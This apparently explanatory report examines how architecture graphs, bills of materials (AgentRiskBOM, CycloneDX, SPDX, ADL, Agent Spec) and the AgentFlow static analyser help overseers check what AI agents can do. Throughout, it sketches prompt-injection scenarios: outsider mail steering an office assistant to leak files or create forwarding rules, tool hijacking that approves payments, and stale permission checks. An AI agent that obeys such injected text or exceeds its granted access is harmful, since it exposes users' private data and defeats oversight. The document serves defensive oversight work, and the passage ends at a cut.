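# Machine-readable system architecture descriptions as inputs to AI oversight

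## What an architecture description records and what overseers want from it

An architecture description is a structured record of a system's parts, the connections between them, the data that flows through those connections and the permissions each part holds. Engineers have long drawn such records for ordinary software, often as boxes and arrows on a whiteboard. A machine-readable description holds the same content in a form that a program can query to answer questions about the system. For AI products, the people with such questions include a company's security staff, its auditors, its regulators and anyone investigating a failure.

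Overseers need a description because an AI product is often more than a single model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) defines compound AI systems as systems that join models, algorithms and tools through explicit control logic. It treats the arrangement of the parts, which it calls workflow topology, and the choice of model for each role as separate design decisions. An overseer who tests only the model learns little about the arrangement, since the same model can be used in a product that summarises documents and in one that pays invoices.

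### A small office assistant

A company might give its employees an assistant that reads their mail, searches the company's shared files and sends messages. The assistant is built around an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read data or to act outside the model. This agent's tools are `read_mail`, `search_files` and `send_message`.

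The agent gets its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that wraps a service, such as a mailbox, and offers tools for it. The application on the employee's screen connects to one or more servers and requests a list of tools from each. Under the MCP specification, every tool has a name and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments it accepts, and usually a text description. The schema for `send_message` might require a recipient, a subject and a body. It accepts any address as the recipient unless its author adds a restriction. The standard is very widely used, with close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July.

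In an MCP application, the language model chooses which of these tools to call while the program is running, which matters a great deal for oversight. With a conventional library, the programmer writes each call into the code, so a reader can see which functions run and when. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 MCP applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% had a blocking approval gate, which requires a person to allow a tool call before it runs. In most of the others, the model could call any enabled tool unconditionally. The office assistant's designers say it has a gate in front of `send_message`.

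### The assistant as a graph

The assistant can be described as a graph with nodes for its model, agent, tools and data stores, and for the outsiders who write to it and receive messages from it. The graph has three kinds of edge. A call edge runs from one part to another that it can start, a data-flow edge shows where information moves, and a permission edge records what a tool's credential allows it to do to a data store.

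| Edge | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → language model | Call | The agent submits the conversation so far and receives text or a requested tool call |
| Agent → `read_mail`; agent → `search_files` | Call | No approval needed |
| Agent → `send_message` | Call | The employee must approve each message |
| Outside senders → mailbox → `read_mail` → agent | Data flow | Text that anyone can write |
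| Shared drive → `search_files` → agent | Data flow | Company documents |
| Agent → `send_message` → recipients | Data flow | Text that the agent composes, to any address |
| `read_mail` → mailbox | Permission | Read, one employee's mail |
| `search_files` → shared drive | Permission | Read, one project folder |
| `send_message` → mail account | Permission | Send in the employee's name |

Together, the call and permission edges determine most of the assistant's authority, meaning what it is able and permitted to do given its tools, credentials, data access and approval rules. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly ties an agent's authority, or action-space, to the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides for itself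 how to reach a goal. For example, an assistant that follows a rigid script but can write to every mailbox in the company has little autonomy and a lot of authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives "an email assistant with write access to any inbox" as an example of an overly broad permission.

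### Three questions for the graph

Overseers want to know which actions untrusted text can reach because of the risk of prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. A program can find these actions by starting at every node where outsiders can write, here the outside senders, and following the data-flow edges until it reaches an agent. From there it follows every call edge, because the model receives mail, files and the employee's request as one body of text and cannot reliably tell who wrote which instructions. In the office assistant, an outsider's mail reaches all three tools. If the program first deletes the edges that have an approval gate, `send_message` drops out, leaving only the actions that an outsider might trigger without approval.

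The computation has to cover the whole graph because the danger comes from combinations of tools. A 16 March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) gives the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. The post cites programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The assistant has all three. Reachability describes only the worst case. It shows that an injected instruction could travel from the mailbox to the outgoing message, but not how often the model would follow one. It is therefore useful for deciding which permissions to grant, but not for estimating how many incidents to expect.

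After an incident, overseers want to know which path led to the harm. Suppose a confidential budget turns up at a competitor's address. The graph narrows the search to paths that run from the shared drive to the outside, and there is only one. Investigators then need a trace, a time-ordered record of the calls and messages in one run, to confirm that the agent took that path and to identify the email that triggered it. A log of actions alone may mislead them. In a hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the audit log looks legitimate. The attacker gets in through the connection between the tool and the agent, which an investigator would find sooner in the graph than in the list of payments.

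To find out what the agent can do today that it could not do last month, the program compares two dated graphs. It lists the new edges, then repeats the reachability computation on both versions and reports which sources can now reach actions they could not reach before. The second step matters more because a single new edge can open many paths. If an administrator widens the `search_files` credential from one project folder to the entire drive, the tool list does not change, but any salary file in the company could now be sent out in a single approved message.

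The comparison covers only part of what people mean by capability. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, separates an agent's action space, which its tools define, from the complexity of the goals it can pursue, which depends on the model, context window and memory. An agent with the same three tools but a better model may be able to do things it couldn't do before, but the graph would show at most a changed version number on one node.

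### Four kinds of description

So far we have assumed that the graph is correct. But a person or a tool has to produce it, and the errors to expect depend on how they do it.

Declared descriptions are the ones people write, namely design documents, diagrams, registers, and bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a product's components). They can contain information that no program can extract, such as the purpose of a connection, but they go stale. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes work inside a large industrial software organisation that was moving its architecture diagrams into text files under version control, a practice known as architecture as code. This makes diagrams machine-readable and lets reviewers see every edit, but it does not keep the files current or show when they no longer match the system. Before the researchers added tooling, architects there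 decided case by case whether to update a document and routinely put it off. A declared description of the office assistant is likely to show the design as of launch day.

A recovered description is extracted from the code, usually by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The description therefore cannot be out of date with that code. Static analysis reveals less about an agent than about other software because the model picks the calls, so the analysis can identify the tools the agent might use but not the order in which it will use them. The list of servers may also be stored outside the code. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of applications keep it in a configuration file, with no common convention for the file's name. One of their examples, ChatMCP, keeps the list in a file on desktop machines and in the browser's local storage on the web. An analyst who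 has the source code of such a program but not the user's settings can tell that it connects to servers, but not which ones.

A program builds observed descriptions, by contrast, from runtime records, so each edge represents something that happened. If an assistant has never emailed a file to an outsider, the description will have no edge for that action, even if nothing prevents the assistant from doing it tomorrow. This omission matters little for reconstructing an incident but is a serious problem for working out the assistant's authority. Gaps in logging make the problem worse. The six agencies warn that tools may operate outside a system's monitoring boundary, that agents may start sub-agents operators don't see, and that fragmented logs obscure how a decision was made.

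Another kind of description, the enforced description, consists of the rules the system itself applies when it allows or refuses an action. If the mail server refuses to send to addresses outside the company, that edge is closed whatever the design document contains. The rules can still differ from what anyone intended, as with the email assistant that can write to any inbox. They can also be out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision when a system checks permissions once at start-up and reuses the result, and that incomplete or outdated allow lists let agents reach resources beyond their intended privilege.

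A description can declare how a system behaves without enforcing it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and an application may skip the confirmation prompt for a tool labeled read-only. But the label is only a hint, and a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Under the specification, applications are to distrust such labels unless they trust the server. The MCP blog recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

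None of the four is enough to answer all three questions, and much of the practical advice to overseers is to compare one with another. The six agencies want operators to keep a trusted registry of agents and periodically reconcile it with the agents that are live. They also want operators to log changes of identity and privilege and audit them for drift.

### Drift and the reflexion model

Drift is any difference between a description and the deployed system, whether it was there from the start or arose later. The standard way of making it precise is thirty years old. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, began from the observation that engineers reason about software with box-and-arrow sketches that are "almost always inaccurate" about the code. They proposed to compute the inaccuracy. An engineer writes down a high-level model, *H*, as a set of arrows between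 boxes. A tool extracts the actual calls from the source code. The engineer then supplies a mapping from files and functions to boxes, and a program pushes every extracted call through the mapping, which produces a second set of arrows, *S*, between the same boxes. Three outcomes are possible for an arrow:

- in both model and code, a convergence (*H* ∩ *S*);
- in the code only, a divergence (*S* \ *H*);
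- in the model only, an absence (*H* \ *S*).

Their main example was the virtual memory subsystem of NetBSD, a Unix operating system of about 250,000 lines of C. A developer who knew other Unix systems but not this one sketched what he expected, wrote a seven-line mapping, and compared his sketch with more than 15,000 extracted calls. Each comparison took twenty seconds. He had expected the paging module to call the file system, but found calls only in the other direction. He concluded that the file system contained optimisations that rely on information from the paging module. At Microsoft, an engineer used the method for four weeks on the Excel spreadsheet program, with a mapping of almost 1,000 entries. The documentation matched the code completely in only one of the cases they describe, a subsystem of 6,000 lines. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan returned to the technique in *Extending and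 Managing Software Reflexion Models* (1997), where they wrote that design documents and source code "drift" apart over time and proposed to exploit the drift rather than remove it.

The three outcomes have very different consequences for the office assistant. The agent calls `search_files` in both the description and the running product, which is a convergence. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only whether the arrow exists. Unless permissions are among the arrows compared, the credential used for the call may still grant more access than the description allows.

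Now suppose the supplier of the mail server has added a tool that creates forwarding rules, which MCP permits because a server's tool list may change. Nobody has updated the description, so the new edge is a divergence. One injected instruction could send all of an employee's future mail to a stranger, and an overseer who ran the reachability computation on the old graph would not find the path.

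Absences, where the description lists something the system lacks, look less alarming but can be worse. If the description still lists a calendar tool that someone has removed, the overseer overestimates the assistant's authority, and little harm follows. If the missing item is the approval gate, the overseer underestimates what the assistant can do without approval. NextChat, one of the applications in the study by Majeed and colleagues, passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. If an assistant had code like that but its design document listed a gate, it would pass the test for unattended actions when judged by the document, even though an email from any outsider could make it send messages.

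The method also misses code left out of the mapping. The NetBSD developer mapped only the subsystems he cared about, so the comparison excluded calls to or from unmapped code. This is convenient for an engineer exploring unfamiliar code, but it is a problem for an overseer, because a server that nobody thought to map produces no divergence.

### Why permissions weigh more than they did

An error in the description of a system that only reads and summarises may expose data or mislead a user, but if the system can also change things, the same error can lead to money being moved or records being deleted. To measure how far agents have moved towards making such changes, Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action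 tools, which modify something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with the sorting in 81% of cases. Over the sixteen months, the share of action tools in total usage rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies.

"Usage" here means downloads of software packages, which were available for 3,854 of the servers, and each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. The office assistant's mail server would add equally to perception and to action, even if the employee never sent a message with it. Downloads also leave out private tools and most remotely hosted servers, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The starting figure is uncertain too, because monthly downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, and a chart caption in the UK AI Security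 Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives 24% rather than 27%. Still, the direction of the change is hard to doubt. The supply of tools has also grown, from about 4,888 public ones in January 2025 to some 177,000 in February 2026. Tools with serious authority have grown at roughly the same rate, with public MCP servers that can execute payments rising from 47 to 1,578 over the same months.

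General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser or run arbitrary code, drove much of the rise, and they make a graph harder to rely on. Stein gives the example of a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code execution with the right token. Only the dedicated tool has an edge that names the data store. If the office assistant acquired a browser, its description could record the new call edge accurately, but the agent could still send email from the employee's webmail without passing through an approval gate.

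## Bills of materials for agents: AgentRiskBOM and the formats it extends

A company that buys the office assistant from a supplier often cannot see its code and has to rely on the supplier's description. For ordinary software, the established form of description is the software bill of materials (SBOM). In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations revised the baseline for what an SBOM should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients, which can run many levels deep because components have components of their own. Each entry gives a component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence and dependencies, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. Whoever writes the list is supposed to mark anything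 they do not know.

SBOMs are good for tracing a known flaw. If someone finds a vulnerability in one version of the mail server package, the company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that version. SBOMs are much less useful for working out what an agent is allowed to do, because giving `search_files` a credential with broader access would not change the SBOM.

### AI-BOMs in CycloneDX and SPDX

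An AI-BOM adds models and datasets to the list. The two most widely used formats for both kinds of bill are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile for a model's architecture and parameters, training methods, performance figures and dependencies, and a Dataset profile for a dataset's sources, collection methods, quality and licence. An AI-BOM for the office assistant would name the language model and its version, along with whatever the model's developer has disclosed about the training data. A customer could use it to check whether a newly reported problem with a model affects the assistant. The assistant's three tools would appear only as software packages, if at all.

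SPDX (2026) published a release candidate for SPDX 3.1 on 26 January, for testing only, and had announced no final version by early September. The candidate has five new profiles, including Safety and Operations. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the number of relationship types has grown from 59 to 76. These types label the edges of an SPDX graph, so the increase gives users more ways to record how parts connect. ISO/IEC has a draft standard based on SPDX 3 that includes the AI and Dataset profiles.

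CycloneDX has supported AI since version 1.5, released in June 2023, according to its published version history. Last December, version 1.7 became the second edition of the international standard *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (Ecma International, 2025). The format covers software, hardware, services and machine learning models, so a supplier can put an SBOM and an AI-BOM in the same file.

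The plans for version 2.0 go much further. CycloneDX announced it for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December, and promised a "blueprint" of a system's zones, trust boundaries and data flows. Under declared behaviour, an agent's file would list what the agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve. A separate part for observed behaviour would list what the delivered system does. Each claim would include its evidence and the name of whoever made it. An overseer could then compare declared and observed behaviour in one file. This comparison is less reliable if the agent writes the observed record itself when it delivers its work, which CycloneDX expects may happen. In that case, a test suite or an outside assessor has to check the record before anyone relies on it.

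### The G7's optional minimum

In May 2026 the G7 cyber security agencies published their own minimum elements for an AI-BOM. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 fields and point out that the G7 document calls them "not mandatory". By contrast, the original US list for SBOMs, from 2021, was meant as a minimum. Friedman and Leiserson accept many of the G7 fields but object to open-ended ones, such as "security controls", which suppliers cannot yet fill in consistently.

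Friedman led the US government's SBOM work for years, and the memo's alternative follows the SBOM pattern. For each dataset, a supplier would give the name, version, location, hash, sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator. For each model, it would give similar details, plus the organisation that first trained the model and any models it derives from. The accompanying SBOM would list agent infrastructure and the software that connects tools. Even if every supplier complied, a customer would learn that the office assistant contains an MCP library, but not that it can send mail in an employee's name.

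### Two formats that declare agents directly

Other designers start from the agent rather than its components. Nederveld (2026), in *Agent Definition Language (ADL)*, proposes a passport-like file containing what another agent, a gateway or a human operator would need to decide whether to trust the agent. Records that change on their own schedule, such as deployment logs and evaluation reports, are kept elsewhere. Every file must give the ADL version, the agent's name, description and version, and the sensitivity of the data the agent handles.

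Tools and permissions are optional in ADL. However, Nederveld requires any program that runs the agent to deny whatever the file does not grant, so an agent without a permissions section is not allowed to do anything. A program that cannot enforce some part of the permissions must warn the user before it starts. If a program followed these rules, the permissions in an ADL file would be enforced as well as declared.

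ADL permissions cover network hosts, files, environment variables, commands and computing resources. A rule could easily limit the office assistant to contacting only the company's mail server, but that server would still deliver to any address. The February draft also has a flag, `requires_confirmation`, that could declare the approval gate on `send_message`. But the draft has no standard tool field for the data source a tool reads, so a program would have to guess which tool uses which source before it could draw the graph.

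ADL's standing is weak. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and Nederveld submitted it as an individual rather than through a working group. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, so the 18 March version expired in September. Nederveld's company, Ironstead Group (2026), filed an intellectual-property statement about the draft in February, which may deter some adopters. ADL also has a competitor, *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026), another individual draft posted in June.

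*Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, by Amini, Benajiba and colleagues at Oracle (2025), presents a format intended instead to let developers write an agent once and run it on several frameworks, the software kits for building agents. An Agent Spec file lists components such as agents, models and tools, and can arrange them in flows. Control-flow edges give the permitted order of the steps, and data-flow edges connect the output of one step to the input of another. Tools come in four types, depending on whether they run in the agent's own environment, in the user's application, on a remote service or through an MCP server.

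Two systems with identical descriptions can behave differently. The Oracle team ran the same files on four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and WayFlow) and got working agents on all of them. On 1,000 factual questions, CrewAI was the most accurate with one type of agent but took far longer to answer, while AutoGen did worse, partly because of how it handles tool calls.

Data-flow edges exist only inside flows. The office assistant is a single agent whose model picks the tools, so its file would list three tools and no data-flow edges. A program could add the edges by assuming the worst case, that anything the agent reads can influence anything it does, but it could not add the permissions. Agent Spec files contain no executable code, which makes them safer to exchange but gives a reader only each tool's name, description and schema. The software also strips API keys and similar secrets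 on export, according to Oracle's *Changelog*. This is sensible, but it removes the credential that determines whether `search_files` covers one folder or the whole drive.

Agent Spec is better supported than ADL. Oracle maintains it as open-source software, and version 26.1.2 also works with the agent frameworks from OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers can now flag a tool as requiring human approval, and can give tools that call remote services a list of allowed web addresses. If the framework builds the agent from the Agent Spec file, developers have to add any new tool there, so they are less likely to forget to update it than they would a separate document.

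### What an AgentRiskBOM contains

In *AgentRiskBOM*, a June 2026 paper from WAI USA Research Labs, Dutta and Moharir aimed to design the record a security reviewer would want. They argue that a list of dependencies may show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval. Their agent bill of materials references an existing SBOM and AI-BOM for packages and models, and adds ten groups of fields. Whoever fills it in can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document, and can give a hash of a prompt instead of its text.

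The paper prints no complete record, so the right-hand column below is an illustration, filled in for the office assistant.

| Field group | Main contents | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, business criticality | IT department; help with mail and files; version 1.0; live |
| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting, linked AI-BOM | Hosted by an outside provider; AI-BOM linked |
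| Prompt policy | Prompt hashes, change control, trusted boundaries, injection mitigations | One prompt hash; incoming mail untrusted |
| Tools | Source, protocol, permissions, side effects, risk tier | `read_mail` and `search_files` read; `send_message` sends to any address |
| Memory and data | Retrieval sources, data classification, retention, retrieval logging | One mailbox and one project folder, both confidential; nothing kept between sessions |
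| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, code, browser and network access, sandboxing | 20 steps; no browser or code execution |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approval gates, emergency stop | Employee approves each `send_message`; no emergency stop |
| Inter-agent | Delegation, shared memory, trust domains, identity | Not applicable |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory writes | Tool calls and approvals only |
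| Provenance | Generating tool, commit hash, timestamp, signature, linked bills | Signed by the supplier; SBOM linked |

A reviewer could see from this record that the agent combines private data, untrusted mail and a way to send messages outside, which makes data theft possible, and that there is one approval gate before messages are sent. The audit row shows that after a leak, investigators could establish which message went out and who approved it, but would find it hard to identify the email that triggered the leak because prompts aren't logged.

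A rule-based program then computes a risk score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy level, the risk tier of the most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and governance weakness. Governance weakness rises when high-risk tools lack approval gates, when logs or an emergency stop are missing, when nobody controls changes to the prompt, or when credentials are too broad. The paper lists the inputs but not their weights, so readers cannot recompute a score from it.

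AutoGPT, an open-source agent that pursues goals over many steps, had the highest score in the study, 71.0. Dutta and Moharir rated it at autonomy level A4 and tool tier T5, with access to internal data. The mean score for the 13 agents was 53.5. Seven were in what the paper calls the high-risk quadrant, with autonomy of at least A3 and a tool of at least tier T4.

Only the agent's most dangerous tool counts towards the score's tool input. If an agent already has a T5 tool, adding a second leaves that input unchanged, even if the two together open a path from private data to the outside. The office assistant's risk comes from this kind of combination. The score may help a security team decide which agents to review first, as AgentRiskBOM proposes, but the reviewer would still need to trace such paths.

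### What the evaluation tested

The study covered 13 open-source projects, including the coding agents Aider and SWE-agent, the document retrieval system PrivateGPT and the multi-agent system MetaGPT. All 13 records passed an automatic check against the schema, and for every type of agent, each field group was on average more than 75% complete. This is decent evidence that the format fits quite different designs. But the projects also include CrewAI and AutoGen, which Amini and colleagues treat as frameworks for building agents. The capabilities of an agent built on either one depend on the tools its developer adds, so a record for the framework can at best describe a typical configuration.

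In the paper's headline result, AgentRiskBOM scores 14 out of 16 for its coverage of 16 capability dimensions, against 1.0 for an SBOM, 1.5 for an AI-BOM and 2.0 for an ML-BOM, which focuses on models and their training. AgentRiskBOM gets full marks on 13 dimensions, half marks on two, and zero on dataset provenance, which it leaves to other bills of materials.

The authors chose the dimensions, and that choice largely determines the result. All three older formats score zero on 13 of the 16, including approval gates and credential scope. The authors' own software computes two of those 13, a comparison of versions with their risk impact and a "forensic readiness score". A list with entries for licences and known vulnerabilities would have favoured the SBOM. A supplier can also provide all of the older bills, which together would score 3.0. The comparison does support the narrower point that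 the older bills have no proper place for permissions, approvals or credentials. CycloneDX 2.0 would add places for some of these if it is released as planned.

A second test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning and missing approval, without carrying out any attacks. A category counted as visible if the bill had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM and 20.9% for an AI-BOM. But Dutta and Moharir decided which fields each category needs and had designed their format around the same risks, so a score near 100% is unsurprising.

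AgentRiskBOM's test for "agentic authority drift" bears most directly on monitoring. The term refers to a change in what an agent can do from one version to the next, not a gap between a description and the deployed system. The test made up to three random changes to each record, 33 in all, including adding a tool, expanding a permission, removing an approval gate and switching off logging. A program then compared the old and new records, found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

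These edits changed the records themselves, so the detector compared two declarations and did not examine a running system. Suppose again that the supplier of the mail server adds a tool for creating forwarding rules. If someone updates the record, the detector will flag the new tool and a reviewer can stop the release. Otherwise the two records are identical and the detector finds nothing, although the assistant has gained a dangerous ability. A detector that catches all 33 edits could still miss every unrecorded change like this one. The result shows that the comparison software works, but comparing typed fields is the easy part. A harder test would change the agents and measure how often their records changed too.

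The auditability scores, which are more informative, combine logging, tamper resistance, log retention, control of prompt changes, hashes of tool descriptions and provenance data. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 and retrieval agents 21.0. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to reconstruct incidents, but they describe open-source projects, and a company that deploys one of these agents may add its own logging. Some of the low scores may also reflect gaps in a project's documentation.

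Dutta and Moharir also checked their risk score against a second scorer that subtracts penalties and uses different weights. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 13 agents, this estimate is rough, with an approximate 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The scorers gave the same risk label, such as Moderate or Elevated, to only six of the 13 agents (46%). A company that allowed Moderate agents and blocked Elevated ones could therefore reach different decisions depending on the scorer. Dutta and Moharir say that human reviewers need to calibrate the thresholds. Even perfect agreement would have shown little about accuracy, because a false entry in the record distorts both scores.

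Dutta and Moharir concede most of this. They call AgentRiskBOM a review artefact, not a safety certificate, and accept that it depends on accurate declarations and that an incomplete record can hide risks. They reply that an explicit record gives reviewers "a concrete object to validate", while attestation, monitoring and incident response supply the assurance. This defence is reasonable, because a reviewer who suspects that the approval gate is missing can check a specific, signed claim, which is easier than finding out from scratch how the assistant works. But validating the claim requires a second source, such as runtime logs or a bill generated automatically from the code, and the study did not include one.

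### Whether to require them

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AI-BOMs eventually but advise against doing so now. They argue that with wide adoption, organisations that keep good records could quickly find out whether a newly reported compromise of a model or dataset affects them. Buyers could also tell carefully sourced components from poor ones, which would give suppliers a reason to improve. The SBOM is an encouraging precedent, with 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026, including a legal requirement in the EU.

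They also argue that these bills are easy to enforce. A customer can check whether one exists and is well formed, and any difference between the bill and the product may be a breach of contract on its face. This is probably the best answer to the worry about false declarations. An inaccurate AgentRiskBOM would not have protected the office assistant's users, but the supplier could be held accountable for the inaccuracy.

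The case against an early mandate is that nobody has agreed on what an AI-BOM must contain. Suppliers would have to present similar data in a different form for each customer, and might spend heavily collecting information that does little to reduce risk. The memo warns that this could slow AI adoption and turn industry against the idea. Some information will be missing anyway, because many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson propose that suppliers record these gaps as "known unknowns". They also admit that the data alone does not make a customer much safer, because someone has to act on it.

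They are most cautious about agents. A running system may start an agent, delegate authority to it, connect it to outside tools and shut it down when the task is finished. They write that an AI-BOM can show what the system is built from, but not its state or behaviour at a given moment. They consider the methods for overseeing such systems promising but too immature to impose on everyone.

They propose starting with a looser duty and tightening it later. Contracts would first require suppliers to keep an inventory and be able to answer questions from it, while a working group of companies, researchers and governments settled the minimum elements. Their model legislation allows 540 days for the document defining those elements and another 180 to write it into procurement rules. The total, almost two years, is longer than action tools took to become the majority of usage in Stein's data.

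For agents, the interim duty may therefore matter more than the eventual standard. The memo's model contract clause covers tools and services "configured as part of" an AI system, so the office assistant's inventory would have to include `send_message`. The memo's list of AI-BOM fields would miss it. But the clause does not mention permissions or approval gates, and it requires the supplier only to keep the inventory, so the customer would still have to ask for it.

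## AgentFlow: recovering an agent's connections from source code

A supplier's bill of materials can be wrong, and anyone with the product's source code can check for errors by generating a second description from it. This is routine for package lists but harder for agents, because the code rarely contains a direct call from an agent to its tools. In *AgentFlow* (July 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues present a static analyser that recovers these connections from Python programs built with five agent frameworks. They ran it on 5,399 GitHub projects. Their scope excludes finished agent products, such as Claude Code, and agents assembled in low-code tools, such as Dify.

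### Connections that the framework creates

A conventional analyser builds a call graph by finding where one function calls another. If `pay_invoice` contains a line that calls `send_email`, the analyser draws an edge between them. An agent program usually has no such line. The developer gives the framework a list of functions, the framework makes them available to the language model, and the model's output determines at runtime which of them run, if any. A conventional analyser detects that the code passes a list to a constructor (a function that creates an object), but it has no rule for treating the listed functions as actions the agent can take.

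Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a short program in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's framework for building agents. It has two agents, ResearchAgent and OpsAgent, and four pieces of framework code connect them to each other and to their tools:

- A decorator, which is a marker on the line above a function, turns `web_search` into a tool, and ResearchAgent's constructor lists it.
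- OpsAgent's constructor lists `send_email`, an object that holds the address of a remote MCP server. The setting `require_approval="always"` puts an approval gate in front of it.
- A handoff declaration lets ResearchAgent transfer the work to OpsAgent.
- A session object stores the conversation in a database file, so that the two agents share a memory.

The program then gives ResearchAgent a request to search for recent updates and notify Alice. The program can send email even though none of its functions calls `send_email`.

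According to OpenAI's *Handoffs* documentation, a handoff appears to the model as a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and it also gives the receiving agent the entire conversation so far unless the developer adds a filter. Text from any web page that ResearchAgent has read can therefore reach OpsAgent, which has the email tool.

### The agent dependency graph

AgentFlow turns a program into an agent dependency graph, which has the same form whichever framework the developer used. There are six types of node:

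| Node type | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A unit that runs a model in a loop | ResearchAgent, OpsAgent |
| Prompt | An agent's instructions | One set for each agent |
| Model | The language model behind an agent | GPT-4o for both |
| Capability | Tools, MCP servers and packaged skills | WebSearch, SendEmail |
| Memory state | Stored conversations and retrieved knowledge | ResearchMem, the shared session |
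| Control policy | Approval gates, guardrails, permission checks | The approval rule on SendEmail |

Three sets of edges connect these nodes. The component edges are undirected and record which pieces belong together, such as an agent and its model. The control-flow edges are directed and run from each agent to the tools and other agents it can start. If a policy *g* guards the step from agent *a* to target *t*, AgentFlow replaces the edge *a* → *t* with *a* → *g* and *g* → *t*. The data-flow edges show where information can travel: from a prompt to an agent, from an agent to a tool as arguments and back as results, from one agent to another, and into and out of memory.

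An agent dependency graph has close equivalents to the call and data-flow edges in the office assistant's graph, but none to its permission edges, so it cannot show how much access a tool's credential grants.

### How AgentFlow builds it

AgentFlow starts by extracting facts from the source code. It has a registry of 143 framework constructs that create agents, tools or connections, with the number per framework ranging from 15 for CrewAI to 48 for the OpenAI Agents SDK. When it recognises one, it traces the names involved back to their definitions. In the example, it follows `send_email` from OpsAgent's tool list to the line that created the object, which contains the server address and the approval setting. It then records its findings as short facts in a common vocabulary, such as `Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail)` and `BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail)`.

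Next, AgentFlow works out the connections inside each agent. It combines the two facts just quoted into the guarded path OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail, and adds data-flow edges for the email's contents and the server's reply.

The last stage connects the agents. The handoff produces a control-flow edge from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent and a data-flow edge for the conversation passed along with it. If one agent writes to a memory and another reads from it, AgentFlow adds a data path through that memory, even if the agents never exchange a message. If a program chooses the next agent at runtime from a fixed set, AgentFlow adds an edge to every agent in the set.

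For the example, the edges that matter most are these:

- **Component:** ResearchAgent with its prompt, GPT-4o, WebSearch, ResearchMem and OpsAgent; OpsAgent with its prompt, GPT-4o and SendEmail; ApprovalPolicy with SendEmail.
- **Control flow:** ResearchAgent → WebSearch; ResearchAgent → OpsAgent; OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail.
- **Data flow:** each prompt → its agent; ResearchAgent ⇄ WebSearch; ResearchAgent ⇄ ResearchMem; ResearchAgent → OpsAgent; OpsAgent ⇄ SendEmail.

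### Running the two published queries by hand

Wang and colleagues publish two queries on the graph. One generates an agent bill of materials by pairing each agent with every prompt, model, capability, memory or other agent it can reach through component edges.

An overseer would probably expect only the direct pairs, five for ResearchAgent and four for OpsAgent, but the published formula gives 14, leaving out each agent's pairing with itself. Component edges have no direction and the query follows any number of them, so in a connected graph like this one it pairs every agent with everything else. One of the 14 pairs joins OpsAgent to WebSearch, which OpsAgent cannot call because the handoff runs only from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent. In the tests, the software reported only 403 agent-to-capability pairs for 784 agents, so it probably lists only direct bindings. Anyone who reimplements the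 query from the paper should also limit it to direct bindings.

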